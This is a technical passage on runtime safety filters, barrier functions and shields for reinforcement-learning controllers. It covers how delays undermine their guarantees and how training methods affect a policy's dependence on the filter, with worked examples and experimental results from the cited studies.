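where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of γ*h*.)

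The less room is left, the more slowly the machine may use it up. With γ = 1 per second, the van may approach at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres away and at 1 m/s when it is 1 metre away. The distance can't shrink faster than exponentially, so *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never reaches zero. Like the set-invariance filters in the docking experiments, the filter changes the policy's command no more than it has to. The next section covers methods that also use barrier functions during training.

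The guarantee requires the inequality to hold when the command acts, but a filter that ignores its delay checks the inequality for an earlier moment. Suppose the van has been standing 10 metres from the wall, its policy always drives as fast as the filter allows, and the filter's distance reading is one second old. Assume also that the van can change speed instantly. For the first second after the van sets off, the reading is still 10 metres, so the filter allows 10 m/s. At the end of that second, the van hits the wall at 10 m/s, even though every command satisfied the inequality for the distance the filter had on record.

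A shorter delay may do no harm. The van's distance from the wall obeys $\dot h(t)=-\gamma h(t-\tau)$, a standard delay equation. If the van starts from rest, it never reaches the wall as long as γτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, and it always does if γτ is larger. With γ = 1, the filter tolerates a delay of 0.37 seconds. With γ = 3, which lets the van approach three times as fast, it tolerates only 0.12 seconds. This filter tolerates some delay, unlike the one that braked at exactly 25 metres, because it slows the van early.

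These figures apply to a policy that always approaches as fast as the filter allows. In this example, a policy that approaches at no more than a fifth of the remaining distance per second would never trigger the filter, and a delay in the filter's reading would not affect it.

### Checking the future state

A filter can recover its guarantee by checking the state in which its command will act. Molnar and colleagues consider a system whose commands take effect after a delay τ:

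$$\dot x(t)=f(x(t))+g(x(t))\,u(t-\tau).$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the command, and *f* and *g* describe how the machine moves. At time *t*, the filter knows the current state and all the commands it has sent during the last τ seconds, which have yet to take effect. It runs the model forward from the current state through those stored commands. The result is the predicted state, $x_p(t)=x(t+\tau)$, and the command that the filter is about to choose will act exactly there. The predicted state therefore obeys

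$$\dot x_p(t)=f(x_p(t))+g(x_p(t))\,u(t),$$

an equation with no delay in it. If the filter imposes the barrier condition on $x_p$, the original proof applies and keeps $x_p$ safe. The real state passes through the same values τ seconds later, so it is safe too. In the braking example, the filter would work out at 29 metres that the car will be at 25 metres when the brakes act, and it would send the command then.

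The proof requires the filter to have the value of the delay, the current state and an accurate model of the machine. Molnar and colleagues assume a constant delay, though they say a suitable predictor could handle varying delays. Singletary and colleagues assume the delay is a whole number of controller periods. Some safe command must also exist at every predicted state. Finally, the commands already under way when the filter starts must keep the machine safe until the first new command acts. If someone switches the filter on when the car is 27 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the car will be 23 metres away before it can brake, and no filter can prevent the crash.

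Singletary and colleagues add that a filter of this kind effectively operates without feedback for the length of the delay. If something disturbs the machine during that time, the filter can't change the commands it has already sent.

Other road users are harder to predict than the machine itself. Molnar and colleagues simulated a car that follows another with a one-second delay. The barrier condition required the following car's speed in metres per second to stay below twice the gap in metres. A filter that did not account for the delay violated this condition even while the front car kept a constant speed. A filter that predicted the motion of both cars, assuming the front car would hold its speed, satisfied the condition until the front car braked.

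The remedy was to plan for the hardest braking the car in front could manage. If its acceleration or braking never exceeds *ā*, a constant-speed prediction is wrong by at most *ā*τ in speed and *ā*τ²/2 in position. With a braking limit of 2.5 m/s² and a delay of one second, these bounds are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 metres. The filter with this margin satisfied the rule throughout, but left a slightly larger gap because the car in front actually braked at only 2 m/s².

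The position error grows with the square of the delay, so this approach works only for short delays. If a reviewer takes a minute, the same formula gives an error of 4.5 kilometres. When a limit depends on human review, the machine will usually have to wait somewhere safe for the answer.

### When the brakes are not strong enough

The car in the first example had 21 metres left when its brakes acted. To stop in that distance from 20 m/s, it would have needed to brake at about 9.5 m/s², but its brakes can reach only 8 m/s². A filter that acts late has to make larger corrections, which may exceed what the machine can do or what its designers permit.

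Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, deal with the two limits together. Their filter doesn't set the acceleration command directly but adjusts how fast the command changes, which lets the barrier condition take account of both the state and the command. Call this rate of change *w*. While the car is braking, the distance limit may require the braking to build up quickly enough, which puts an upper bound on *w*. The limit on the command requires it not to build up too far, which puts a lower bound on *w*. In symbols, the two conditions are

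$$b_e w\ge a_e\quad\text{and}\quad b_u w\ge a_u,$$

where the *a*s and *b*s are numbers that the filter computes from the predicted state and the current command. When $b_e$ is negative and $b_u$ is positive, *w* has to lie between $a_u/b_u$ and $-a_e/|b_e|$. Such a value exists only if

$$a_e\,b_u+a_u\,|b_e|\le 0.$$

It can therefore be possible to meet each limit alone but not both together, so an engineer has to check this inequality for each design. Kiss and colleagues also show how the choice of *h* affects whether the limits conflict. They conflict in fewer states if the required gap includes the distance needed to slow to the speed of the car in front than if it depends only on the following car's own speed.

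The simulated car started 105 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. The car was travelling at 20 m/s, and its target speed was 24 m/s. Neither braking nor acceleration could exceed 1.96 m/s², and commands took effect after 1.2 seconds. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car got too close to the vehicle in front and then braked harder than the limit allowed. With a filter that predicted the state correctly, the car behaved as it would have without the delay, except that its commands were sent 1.2 seconds earlier.

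Kiss and colleagues then gave the filter the wrong delay, 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2. The prediction now fell short, and the car got too close again. With an added safety margin that grows near the boundary, the car kept to both limits. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the system stays safe if this margin is at least as large as the disturbance that the wrong prediction causes. If the disturbance is larger, the system may leave the safe region, but the theorem bounds how far it can go.

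The margin adds a positive amount to both $a_e$ and $a_u$, which narrows the range of permitted values for *w* and can leave it empty. A filter that allows for a poorly known delay can therefore have no permissible command in a situation where a less cautious filter still has one. The evidence for this method so far comes from simulation, and Kiss and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work.

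### Shields that see the past

Shields usually work with discrete states and time steps, so they need a different way of handling delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent that controls everything else and tries to cause an accident. Without delay, the shield allows every action that leaves the agent able to avoid an accident forever, whatever the opponent does.

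With a delay of δ steps, the shield receives the world's state from δ steps ago and the agent's actions since then. It doesn't receive the other player's moves over those steps, so the world could now be in any of several states. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still be sure of staying safe from all of them while its information keeps arriving late. The work of calculating these actions directly grows exponentially with the delay, so the method starts with short delays and works up. If the agent can't be sure of staying safe from a state with a delay of one step, it can't with a delay of two either, and the calculation can drop that state.

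When an action fails the test, the shield chooses a replacement by scoring the possible current states and picking the action with the best average score. The score can be the number of steps to the nearest accident, or the longest delay under which the agent could still stay safe. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proves that these two scores can differ by any amount, so the first is a poor substitute for the second. An agent may be many steps from any accident and still be unable to stay safe under a short delay, because the path ahead leads to a point where the right move depends on information that hasn't arrived. Or it may be very close to an accident and tolerate a long delay, if its surroundings are so predictable that it always knows where it is.

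Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They made its standard autonomous driver more reckless and built shields for delays of zero to three half-second steps. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights or signs. The shield could act only on the reckless driver's car, and it received information about the other car late. As a precaution, the shield's model overestimated how fast the cars accelerate and underestimated how well they brake.

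The shielded car avoided a collision in every test, over a range of starting positions and speeds. With longer delays, the shield started braking earlier and intervened for longer. It also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because it intervened based on the worst the other car might have done and stopped when later information ruled that out. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three.

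In the second scenario, the car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The model let a pedestrian move 1 metre per step in any direction, so after three steps someone could be 3 metres closer than when last observed. The shield had to prevent the car from going faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was nearer the crosswalk than the car. The car never broke this rule. But rounding positions and speeds to whole steps sometimes put the game in a state where the shield had no safe action, so the proof didn't cover the car then. Cano Córdoba thinks a finer model would make such errors negligible.

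A simpler test measured what the extra caution costs. A robot collected treasures in a grid world with dead ends while a child chased it, and the shield had to keep the two from colliding. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, with replacement actions chosen by distance from an accident:

| Delay, in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
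| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures and the shield intervened 34% more often. The robot's goal and method were the same in each row; only the shield had become stricter. An engineer who judged a policy's dependence on its shield by the intervention rate would have wrongly concluded that the robot had become more reckless.

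These experiments show that a shield can keep a reckless driver safe despite late information, if its designers know the longest possible delay and accept worse performance. They don't show what happens when the designers don't expect the delay, because Cano Córdoba and colleagues built each shield for the delay it would face. According to the thesis, the method needs a deterministic model, may be so cautious that users lose patience, and has undefined behaviour if the real world departs from the model.

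### What control engineers know about optimal controllers

Control engineers have long measured how much error a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying out. For a linear system, they consider a sine wave travelling once round the loop, from command to machine to sensor to controller. At the crossover frequency, the wave returns at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency that would make the loop unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable.

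A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians to a wave of frequency ω. The delay margin, the longest extra delay that the loop tolerates, is therefore

$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{\text{phase margin in radians}}{\text{crossover frequency}}.$$

A phase margin of 60 degrees is 1.05 radians, so a loop with a crossover at 10 radians per second tolerates about 0.1 seconds of delay. With the same phase margin, a controller that reacts faster tolerates less delay, only about 0.01 seconds for a crossover at 100 radians per second. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the smallest delay calculated across them is the limit.

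A stable loop can still be unsafe, however. The van that approached the wall at a speed of γ times its measured distance forms a loop of this kind, with a phase margin of 90 degrees and a crossover at γ. For γ = 1, its delay margin is 1.57 seconds, but the van hits the wall with any delay above 0.37 seconds. Between those two delays the loop is stable, so if the wall weren't solid, the van would swing past its position and eventually settle there.

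A linear controller that measures the whole state exactly and minimises a quadratic cost has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and it stays stable if the loop's gain falls by up to half or rises by any amount. In practice, a controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control does this with a Kalman filter, which gives the best estimate when the noise is Gaussian, and applies the optimal feedback to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

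The proof is a single example, an unstable machine with two state variables:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The controller sees only *y*, the first variable plus measurement noise *v* of intensity 1, while a random disturbance *w* of intensity σ pushes both variables. The cost to minimise is the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², so *q* sets how much errors matter compared with effort. Now suppose the actuator is really *m* times as strong as the controller assumes. Doyle's calculation shows that the loop can be stable only if

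$$m<1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

An actuator that is 5.6% too strong makes the optimal controller unstable when *q* = σ = 1, and less than 0.1% is enough when *q* = σ = 1,000. Raising *q* and σ further can make the margin arbitrarily small. Engineers at the time often raised these two numbers to try to make a controller less sensitive, but Doyle pointed out that doing so has the opposite effect here.

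In the same example with *q* = 1, if the controller measured both variables exactly, the phase margin would be 62 degrees and the delay margin 0.27 seconds. Estimating the state instead, with σ = 1, cuts them to 9 degrees and 0.13 seconds. Even with exact measurements, a large phase margin does not protect against delay. Raising *q* from 1 to 1,000 increases the phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees but moves the crossover frequency from 4 to 34 radians per second, so the delay margin falls to 0.045 seconds.

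Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, looked at errors in the controller instead of the machine. They took controllers produced by several standard methods, including methods designed to make the loop robust, and found examples where a vanishingly small change in the controller's coefficients destabilised the loop. They called such controllers fragile and observed that they usually also had extremely poor gain and phase margins. Doyle's example shows why. The strengths of the controller and the actuator multiply in the loop, so a controller whose output is 5.6% too strong does the same damage as an actuator with the same error.

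P. M. Mäkilä of Tampere University of Technology objected to the argument, and the objections were published with a reply in Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?" [with reply]*. Mäkilä held that the problem was already well known, that it came from a poor choice of examples, and that changing the optimisation criteria would easily fix it. Moreira and Basilio later argued in *Fragility problem revisited* that the margin Keel and Bhattacharyya had used can be very conservative, making a controller look more fragile than it is, and proposed two other measures.

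Mäkilä's objections are mainly about how often to expect fragile controllers. Examples can't settle that, especially if they were chosen to make a point. But the suggestion that different criteria would fix the problem is consistent with Doyle's result that an optimiser reliably provides robustness only if the criteria include it.

### What carries over to learned policies

The systems that reinforcement learning deals with include linear ones, so Doyle's single linear example refutes any general claim that optimal policies tolerate small errors in the machine. The example doesn't show that learned policies usually have tiny margins, because they are seldom exactly optimal and training may have exposed them to varied conditions.

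The margins depend on linearity. An engineer can replace a neural network with a linear approximation around one operating condition, such as steady driving at 20 m/s, and calculate its margins there. The results hold for small deviations from that condition. They are of little use for a policy that brakes gently at 30 metres and hard at 10, because its gain differs between those distances. A runtime filter adds a further problem because it changes the loop every time it intervenes. Margins calculated while the filter is idle describe the policy alone, but the crash in the first example happens while the filter is active.

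Rounding a network's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware raises a concern similar to Keel and Bhattacharyya's. Their examples are a reason to test the rounded network again in its control loop, but they don't show how often rounding does harm. A network has many more coefficients than the controllers in those examples, so an error in any one coefficient may matter much less.

The arguments about braking distance, barrier functions and prediction don't require linearity. Molnar and colleagues and Kiss and colleagues prove their theorems for nonlinear systems, and their filters need no information about how the policy chooses its commands. They do need a good model of the machine, and for a robot with soft joints or a car on ice, that model may be harder to obtain than a policy.

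None of these delay experiments used a learned policy, so they don't directly measure how much more harm a frozen learned policy does as its filter's delay grows. The filters of Kiss, Molnar and Singletary and their colleagues corrected conventional controllers, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues used a driver that came with the simulator. In tests where an undelayed filter never intervened, such as some of the pendulum tests, adding a delay would change nothing unless it caused the filter to intervene by mistake.

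A late filter can also be worse than no filter. Suppose a filter pushes a car to the left whenever the car is too near the right-hand edge of its lane. The push moves the car sideways at 2 m/s, and the filter's readings are 1.5 seconds old. The filter therefore keeps pushing for 1.5 seconds after the car is clear of the edge, which carries the car 3 metres further, across most of a lane and perhaps into oncoming traffic. A policy that sometimes drifts towards the edge but always corrects itself would be safer without the filter.

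## Training methods meant to remove the dependence

A policy that fails when its filter is late or missing could often have learned to act safely without it, but its training didn't reward doing so. When a shield stops the van from accelerating at the parked lorry, the van's rewards there don't depend on how often it proposes accelerating, so an algorithm that learns from those rewards won't learn to propose it less often. Training in other situations can still change how often the van proposes it, because the same neural network proposes actions in every situation. If accelerating is rewarded on the open road, the network may come to propose it more often behind the lorry too.

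As with the shielded snakes, the filter prevents the crash, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid it. Most remedies either penalize the policy each time the filter corrects it or let some unsafe actions through late in training.

### Many proposals, one action

Many filters for continuous commands replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe one. Suppose a filter caps a van at 50 km/h in a narrow street, where the most rewarding speed is 30 because parcels break at higher speeds. The filter changes proposals of 55, 60 and 200 to 50, so all three lead to the same next state and the same reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this mapping of several unsafe proposals to one executed action "action aliasing".

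Aliasing can leave a policy worse at its task as well as dependent on its filter. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and then shift the policy's proposals in the direction that raises the estimate. If the van's policy proposes 60, a perfect critic gives 60 the same value as 55 or 65. The estimate has no slope there, so the policy never learns to propose 30, and the van keeps driving at 50.

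Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building the filter into training. An engineer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic judges proposals and has to learn the filter's effect from data. Or the engineer can make it the last layer of the policy, so that the critic judges only executed actions. With *a* for the proposal, *ā* for the executed action, *Q* for the critic's estimate and θ for the network's parameters, the policy layer turns the update into a product:

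$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \bar a}\cdot\frac{\partial \bar a}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}.$$

The critic now correctly estimates that slowing down from 50 would help, but the middle factor is zero because changing the proposal from 60 to 59 doesn't change the executed speed. The product is therefore zero. With several commands, such as speed and steering, only the part of the update perpendicular to the boundary disappears. At a corner where two limits meet, more of the update disappears.

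Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best attainable value. They also prove that the updates are identical for a class of algorithms with randomised policies and a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions. The designs differ for policies that always propose the same action in a given state. For these policies, the zero in the product is exact in one design, while the critic in the other is seldom perfectly flat, and its errors may happen to push the policy back across the boundary.

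Their experiments fit this account. They trained policies to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, steer round obstacles and manage a building's energy, with seven training runs for each set-up. With a deterministic algorithm and no remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where putting it in the policy worked slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

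The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, $w\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2$. With *w* = 0.1, the van loses 10 units for proposing 60 and 2.5 for proposing 55, so the two proposals no longer score the same. Earlier researchers had added the same expression to the training loss for a filter inside the policy. That moves the proposals towards the boundary but no further, because the penalty falls to zero at 50. Markgraf and colleagues added a second critic that estimates all future corrections. This critic also discourages an action that is safe now but will need a correction two steps later, so the policy can move well inside the boundary.

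With the better of these two additions, the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Penalties didn't always help, and with the randomised algorithm they slightly lowered the return in the obstacle task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles. Both designs keep the filter at test time, so the comparison doesn't measure how safe any of these policies would be without it.

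### What a penalty can and can't teach

In theory, even a tiny penalty on corrections is enough to end the dependence. For any policy that sometimes triggers its filter, there is another that proposes the filter's replacement actions itself. Both execute the same actions and collect the same task reward, but only the first is penalized. A policy that triggers the filter therefore can't be the best one, as long as the filter leaves safe actions alone. An unsafe proposal gains nothing when the filter replaces it, but in training without a filter, speeding brings a real gain, so a penalty for violations must be large enough to outweigh that gain.

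The argument applies to the best policy, and trained policies fall short of it. A very small penalty can be lost in training noise, and a very large one can outweigh the task reward. In the spacecraft and snake experiments, penalising interventions removed the dependence in some set-ups and barely reduced it in others. When the most rewarding safe action lies exactly on the boundary, a policy that aims for it with small random errors will also overshoot about half the time. During training, the filter trims these overshoots and the policy receives only small penalties for them. Without the filter, the policy carries out every overshoot.

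In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested the penalty on a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight. They set the position limits 5% inside the ends of the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The filter simulated the next 20 control steps to check whether the drone could stay within its limits, and made the smallest correction that kept it there. They combined three changes to ordinary training: filtering the actions, penalising the squared size of each correction, and starting every episode from a state the filter could keep safe.

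With the filter on at test time, the combination earned up to 7.3% more reward than training with no filter and no penalty, and up to 2.0% more than the best version with a penalty for violations. It also reduced chattering, the jerky flight that results when a policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter corrects it, and a measure of how fast the commands changed fell by up to 75%. During training, the drone broke a limit on 0.22% of steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training. The figure isn't zero because the limits were softened slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. Each training step took five times as long, but the policies reached 80% of their final return ten times faster.

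When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off after training, every policy broke the limits. Heavier penalties for corrections or violations reduced the number of violations but never eliminated them. The researchers conclude that engineers shouldn't remove the filter, even if the policy was penalised for corrections during training. Their count of violations doesn't show how far past the limit the drone flew. The test was also demanding, because the reward encouraged the drone to cross the limit on every lap, but dependence on the filter matters most in tasks like this.

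### Fading the shield out

An engineer can expose the policy to some of the danger instead of representing it with a penalty. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is, and in another it must get past a faster robot. The shield allowed only actions after which the agent could still be sure of avoiding disaster and reaching its goal.

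All the shielded agents trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes. For some, the researchers then switched it off at once. For others, they applied it with a probability *p* that they lowered gradually from 1 to 0, so that a forbidden action occasionally got through and earned its bad reward. Learning continued in both cases, up to 5,000 episodes in all. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six worlds:

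| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield, switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield, faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |

The agents that lost their shield suddenly can't have had any violations in their first 1,000 episodes, so they failed in nearly half of the remaining 4,000. The violation count during learning makes the gradual fade-out look better than it was, because the shield was still catching many forbidden actions. The count after learning is better evidence. By that count, the agents whose shield was faded out had a hundredth as many violations as those that lost it suddenly.

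Even a sudden switch-off led to fewer violations than training without a shield, whereas the shielded snakes and cars of the earlier experiments did worse than their unshielded counterparts. This is probably because these worlds are hard to learn and the agents kept training after the shield was removed. In the maze, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survives and reaches the goal after about 47. An unshielded agent may therefore go a long time without finding any reward worth learning from. The agents that lost their shield had already found the goal and then had thousands of episodes to learn about the traps, while the snakes' parameters stayed fixed once the shield was off.

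Carr and colleagues removed only the shield. Their agents still used a separate program to work out which states the world could currently be in, and could not have run without it.

Fading can teach an agent only about harm that occurs during the fade-out, a weakness that penalties don't share. In the world with the faster robot, the shield blocked moves with a very small chance of a collision, and unshielded agents that made those moves rarely collided. If a forbidden move ends in disaster once in 10,000 tries and the agent tries it 1,000 times during the fade-out, there is about a 90% chance that it never sees the disaster and so learns that the move is safe. A penalty on corrections applies every time the filter corrects a move, whether or not the move would have caused harm.

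For the same reason, a penalty also teaches the agent the filter's mistakes. If a shield is too cautious, a penalised agent learns to be too cautious as well, while an agent whose shield is gradually removed can discover that some forbidden moves were harmless. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield where it is overly strict and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical to safety.

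### A filter and a barrier reward

The strongest claim that a policy can outgrow its filter comes from Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*. During training, a filter based on a control barrier function *h*, like those in the braking examples, changes the policy's proposed velocity *v* just enough that *h* doesn't fall faster than α*h*. Because this is a single linear condition, a formula gives the corrected velocity $\bar v$ directly, which keeps the filter fast enough for thousands of simulations in parallel. The reward includes an extra term:

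$$r_{\text{barrier}}=\min\big(\nabla h\cdot v+\alpha h,\ 0\big)+\Big(e^{-\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big).$$

The first part measures how far the proposal misses the barrier condition. The second is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and α is 1 per second, so it may approach at up to 2 m/s. The filter reduces proposals of 2.5 and 5 m/s to 2 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the proposal of 2.5 scores −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13, and the proposal of 5 scores −3 − 1 = −4. The term removes the aliasing by giving different scores to proposals that lead to the same movement.

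They tested each part of the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs that succeeded:

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

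The two policies trained with the filter look the same while it is on, but when it is off, the one trained with the filter alone fails in 61% of runs, more than the policy trained with neither filter nor barrier reward. Training with both reduces the failure rate to 7%, which is still seven times the rate with the filter on. Whether such a policy is safe to deploy without a filter depends on how much harm a collision would do.

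The table also suggests that nearly all of the benefit came from the barrier reward. Without a filter at test time, the policy trained with both the barrier reward and the filter scored 92.7%, and the one trained with the reward alone scored 91.9%. Chance in 1,000 test runs could easily produce that difference. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the scores were 91.7% and 87.6%. That gap is too wide to be chance in the test runs, but it could still reflect luck in training, since there was apparently only one trained policy per method. The filter clearly reduced collisions during training, and policies learned faster with it than from the barrier reward alone.

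The low score for ordinary training also needs some caution, because a heavier penalty for collisions might have closed part of the gap between 51.4% and 91.9%. That robot lost 1 unit of reward for a collision and gained up to 20 for each step straight towards the goal at full speed, while the barrier term had a weight of 100.

Yang and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran the robot without a filter. It walked round obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier method stumbled. They argue that a filter is poorly suited to such a robot because the robot has little spare computing power and its estimates of its own state are noisy. The demonstrations show that the approach can work on a real machine, but they include no failure rates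 or comparison with the filter on. The evidence on how much safety the robot loses without the filter therefore still comes from the table of simulation results.

The method's theorem bounds how far *h* can fall in a simulation that moves in small time steps, provided every velocity meets the barrier condition. The filter ensures this during training, but nothing ensures it once the policy runs without the filter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound in that case.

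### Training under a stricter or looser limit

Constraint tightening means training under a stricter limit than the one that will apply in use. In theory, an optimal policy's cost reaches the limit whenever going beyond it would bring more reward. So if the cost must stay below *d*, an engineer can train with a limit of *d* − *m* and keep *m* in reserve for sensor faults, worn brakes and anything else the simulator left out. The condition that Tangri and Calliess derived from Cantelli's inequality tightens the limit in this way, with a reserve that depends on how much the cost varies between episodes. The three-action example showed that how much harm a reserve prevents depends on where the threshold lies.

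Choosing *m* by worst-case reasoning rarely works over long horizons. Suppose the real probabilities of the next state differ from the simulator's by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), and that no step costs more than *C*. The expected total cost can then differ by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, *C* = 1 and an error of one part in a thousand, the reserve is 9.9. If the threshold is 10, the engineer would have to train with a threshold of 0.1. In practice, the engineer has to set the reserve by measuring how much the cost rises in varied simulations.

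Tightening a runtime filter during training works differently and can backfire. Suppose engineers train the full-throttle van with its governor set at 75 km/h, as a precaution, and deploy it with the governor at 80. The van drives at 80 and the safety margin is lost, because the stricter governor kept the van slower in training but the policy never learned to limit its own speed. If training had penalized speeds above 75, the van would have learned to drive at 75 by itself and would still do so with the governor at 80.

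The opposite approach is to train under a loose limit, or none, and deploy under a strict one. A crash in a simulator does no damage, and a policy that has crashed many times has learned what leads to a crash and perhaps how to recover from a near miss. The spacecraft trained without a filter but penalized for speeding are the best example so far, since they docked equally well with and without one common type of filter.

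This approach works badly when the strict limit changes how the machine responds. In three dimensions, those same spacecraft usually docked without a filter but hardly ever with a more intrusive one. The figure-of-eight drones that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without a filter also earned less reward when they flew with one. On a real drone, policies trained with the filter earned up to 20% more reward than unpenalised policies trained without it. Penalising the latter for violations during training reduced that advantage to 1.5%, so a policy that has learned to stay away from the limit loses little when a filter is added.

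### Planning for the worst filter

A robust CMDP replaces the single model of the world with a set of models, $\mathcal U$, and asks for a policy that keeps to the threshold in all of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U} J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Designers usually fill the set with worlds that differ in physical conditions, such as a heavier load or a slippery road. They can also treat the filter as part of the world and include one world where it acts half a second late and another where it is missing. A policy that meets the threshold in every world in that set also meets it without the filter.

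Removing the filter at random in some training episodes is a much weaker requirement than the robust version. Suppose the filter is on in 99% of episodes, the policy has no cost in those, and the average cost can be at most 2. The policy could then have a cost of 200 in each episode without the filter, whereas the robust version would limit it to 2. Fading the shield out, as Carr and colleagues did, comes closer to the robust version as the shield's share of episodes falls to zero.

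The robust problem is also harder to solve than an ordinary CMDP, whose linear programme assumes a single model. With a set of models, each policy can have a different worst case, and the model that is worst for reward may not be worst for cost. The choice of models matters too. If the set includes one in which no policy can meet the threshold, such as one where the brakes don't work, the problem has no solution. If it includes many unlikely models, the policy may be too cautious in ordinary conditions.

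Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take a related approach to false observations. They maximise the ordinary return while requiring the return under the worst permitted disturbance to stay above a set level. Earlier methods added a robustness term to the objective with a fixed weight, which engineers had to find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues show that this weight is a fixed Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm instead raises the multiplier while the condition is unmet and lowers it once the condition holds. The same method could keep a policy's cost without its filter below a threshold, though they didn't try that.

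Their theory also shows that such methods can guarantee little. It bounds the return a disturbance can remove by the average change in the policy's action probabilities, multiplied by 2*R*/(1 − γ)², where *R* is the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000*R*. A 1% change in the action probabilities then gives a bound of 200*R*, which is the largest possible difference in return between any two policies. Reducing the bound is a useful training objective, but the bound doesn't certify the result.

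### The case for keeping the filter

These methods all assume that a policy should be able to work without its filter. Oh and colleagues see no need for that, and they prove that a perfect filter doesn't reduce long-run performance. The core of the proof compares the best filtered policy with the best safe one. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy achieves the same return behind it, and the best filtered policy does at least as well. The filter also ensures that every executed action is safe, whatever the policy proposes, so a policy and its filter together amount to a safe policy and can't beat the best one. The best filtered return therefore equals the best safe return, and if training comes within ε of the first, the policy and its filter come within ε of the second.

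The proof shows why the filter has to be permissive. If it also blocks some safe actions, it may rule out the best safe policy, and the loss is then permanent. The proof also shows that, with a perfect filter, the policy doesn't need a penalty or any information that the filter exists.

Wu and colleagues extend the argument to contests. Their simulated four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first train a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then train the playing policy with that filter in place. They argue that a single policy trained for both safety and tactics tends to become too timid or too reckless, and that a good opponent can exploit either. Because the policy trains with the same filter it uses in play, it adapts to what the filter will do.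 In the symmetric version of the game, their robots had the highest win rate and rating against eight methods that taught safety to the policy itself, and the strongest opponent among those tested gained least against them.

They also prove that if both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can do better in the real game by switching to another safe strategy. The result covers only opponents that stick to safe moves. The robots' learned filters are approximations, so the contests support the approach but don't test the theorem.

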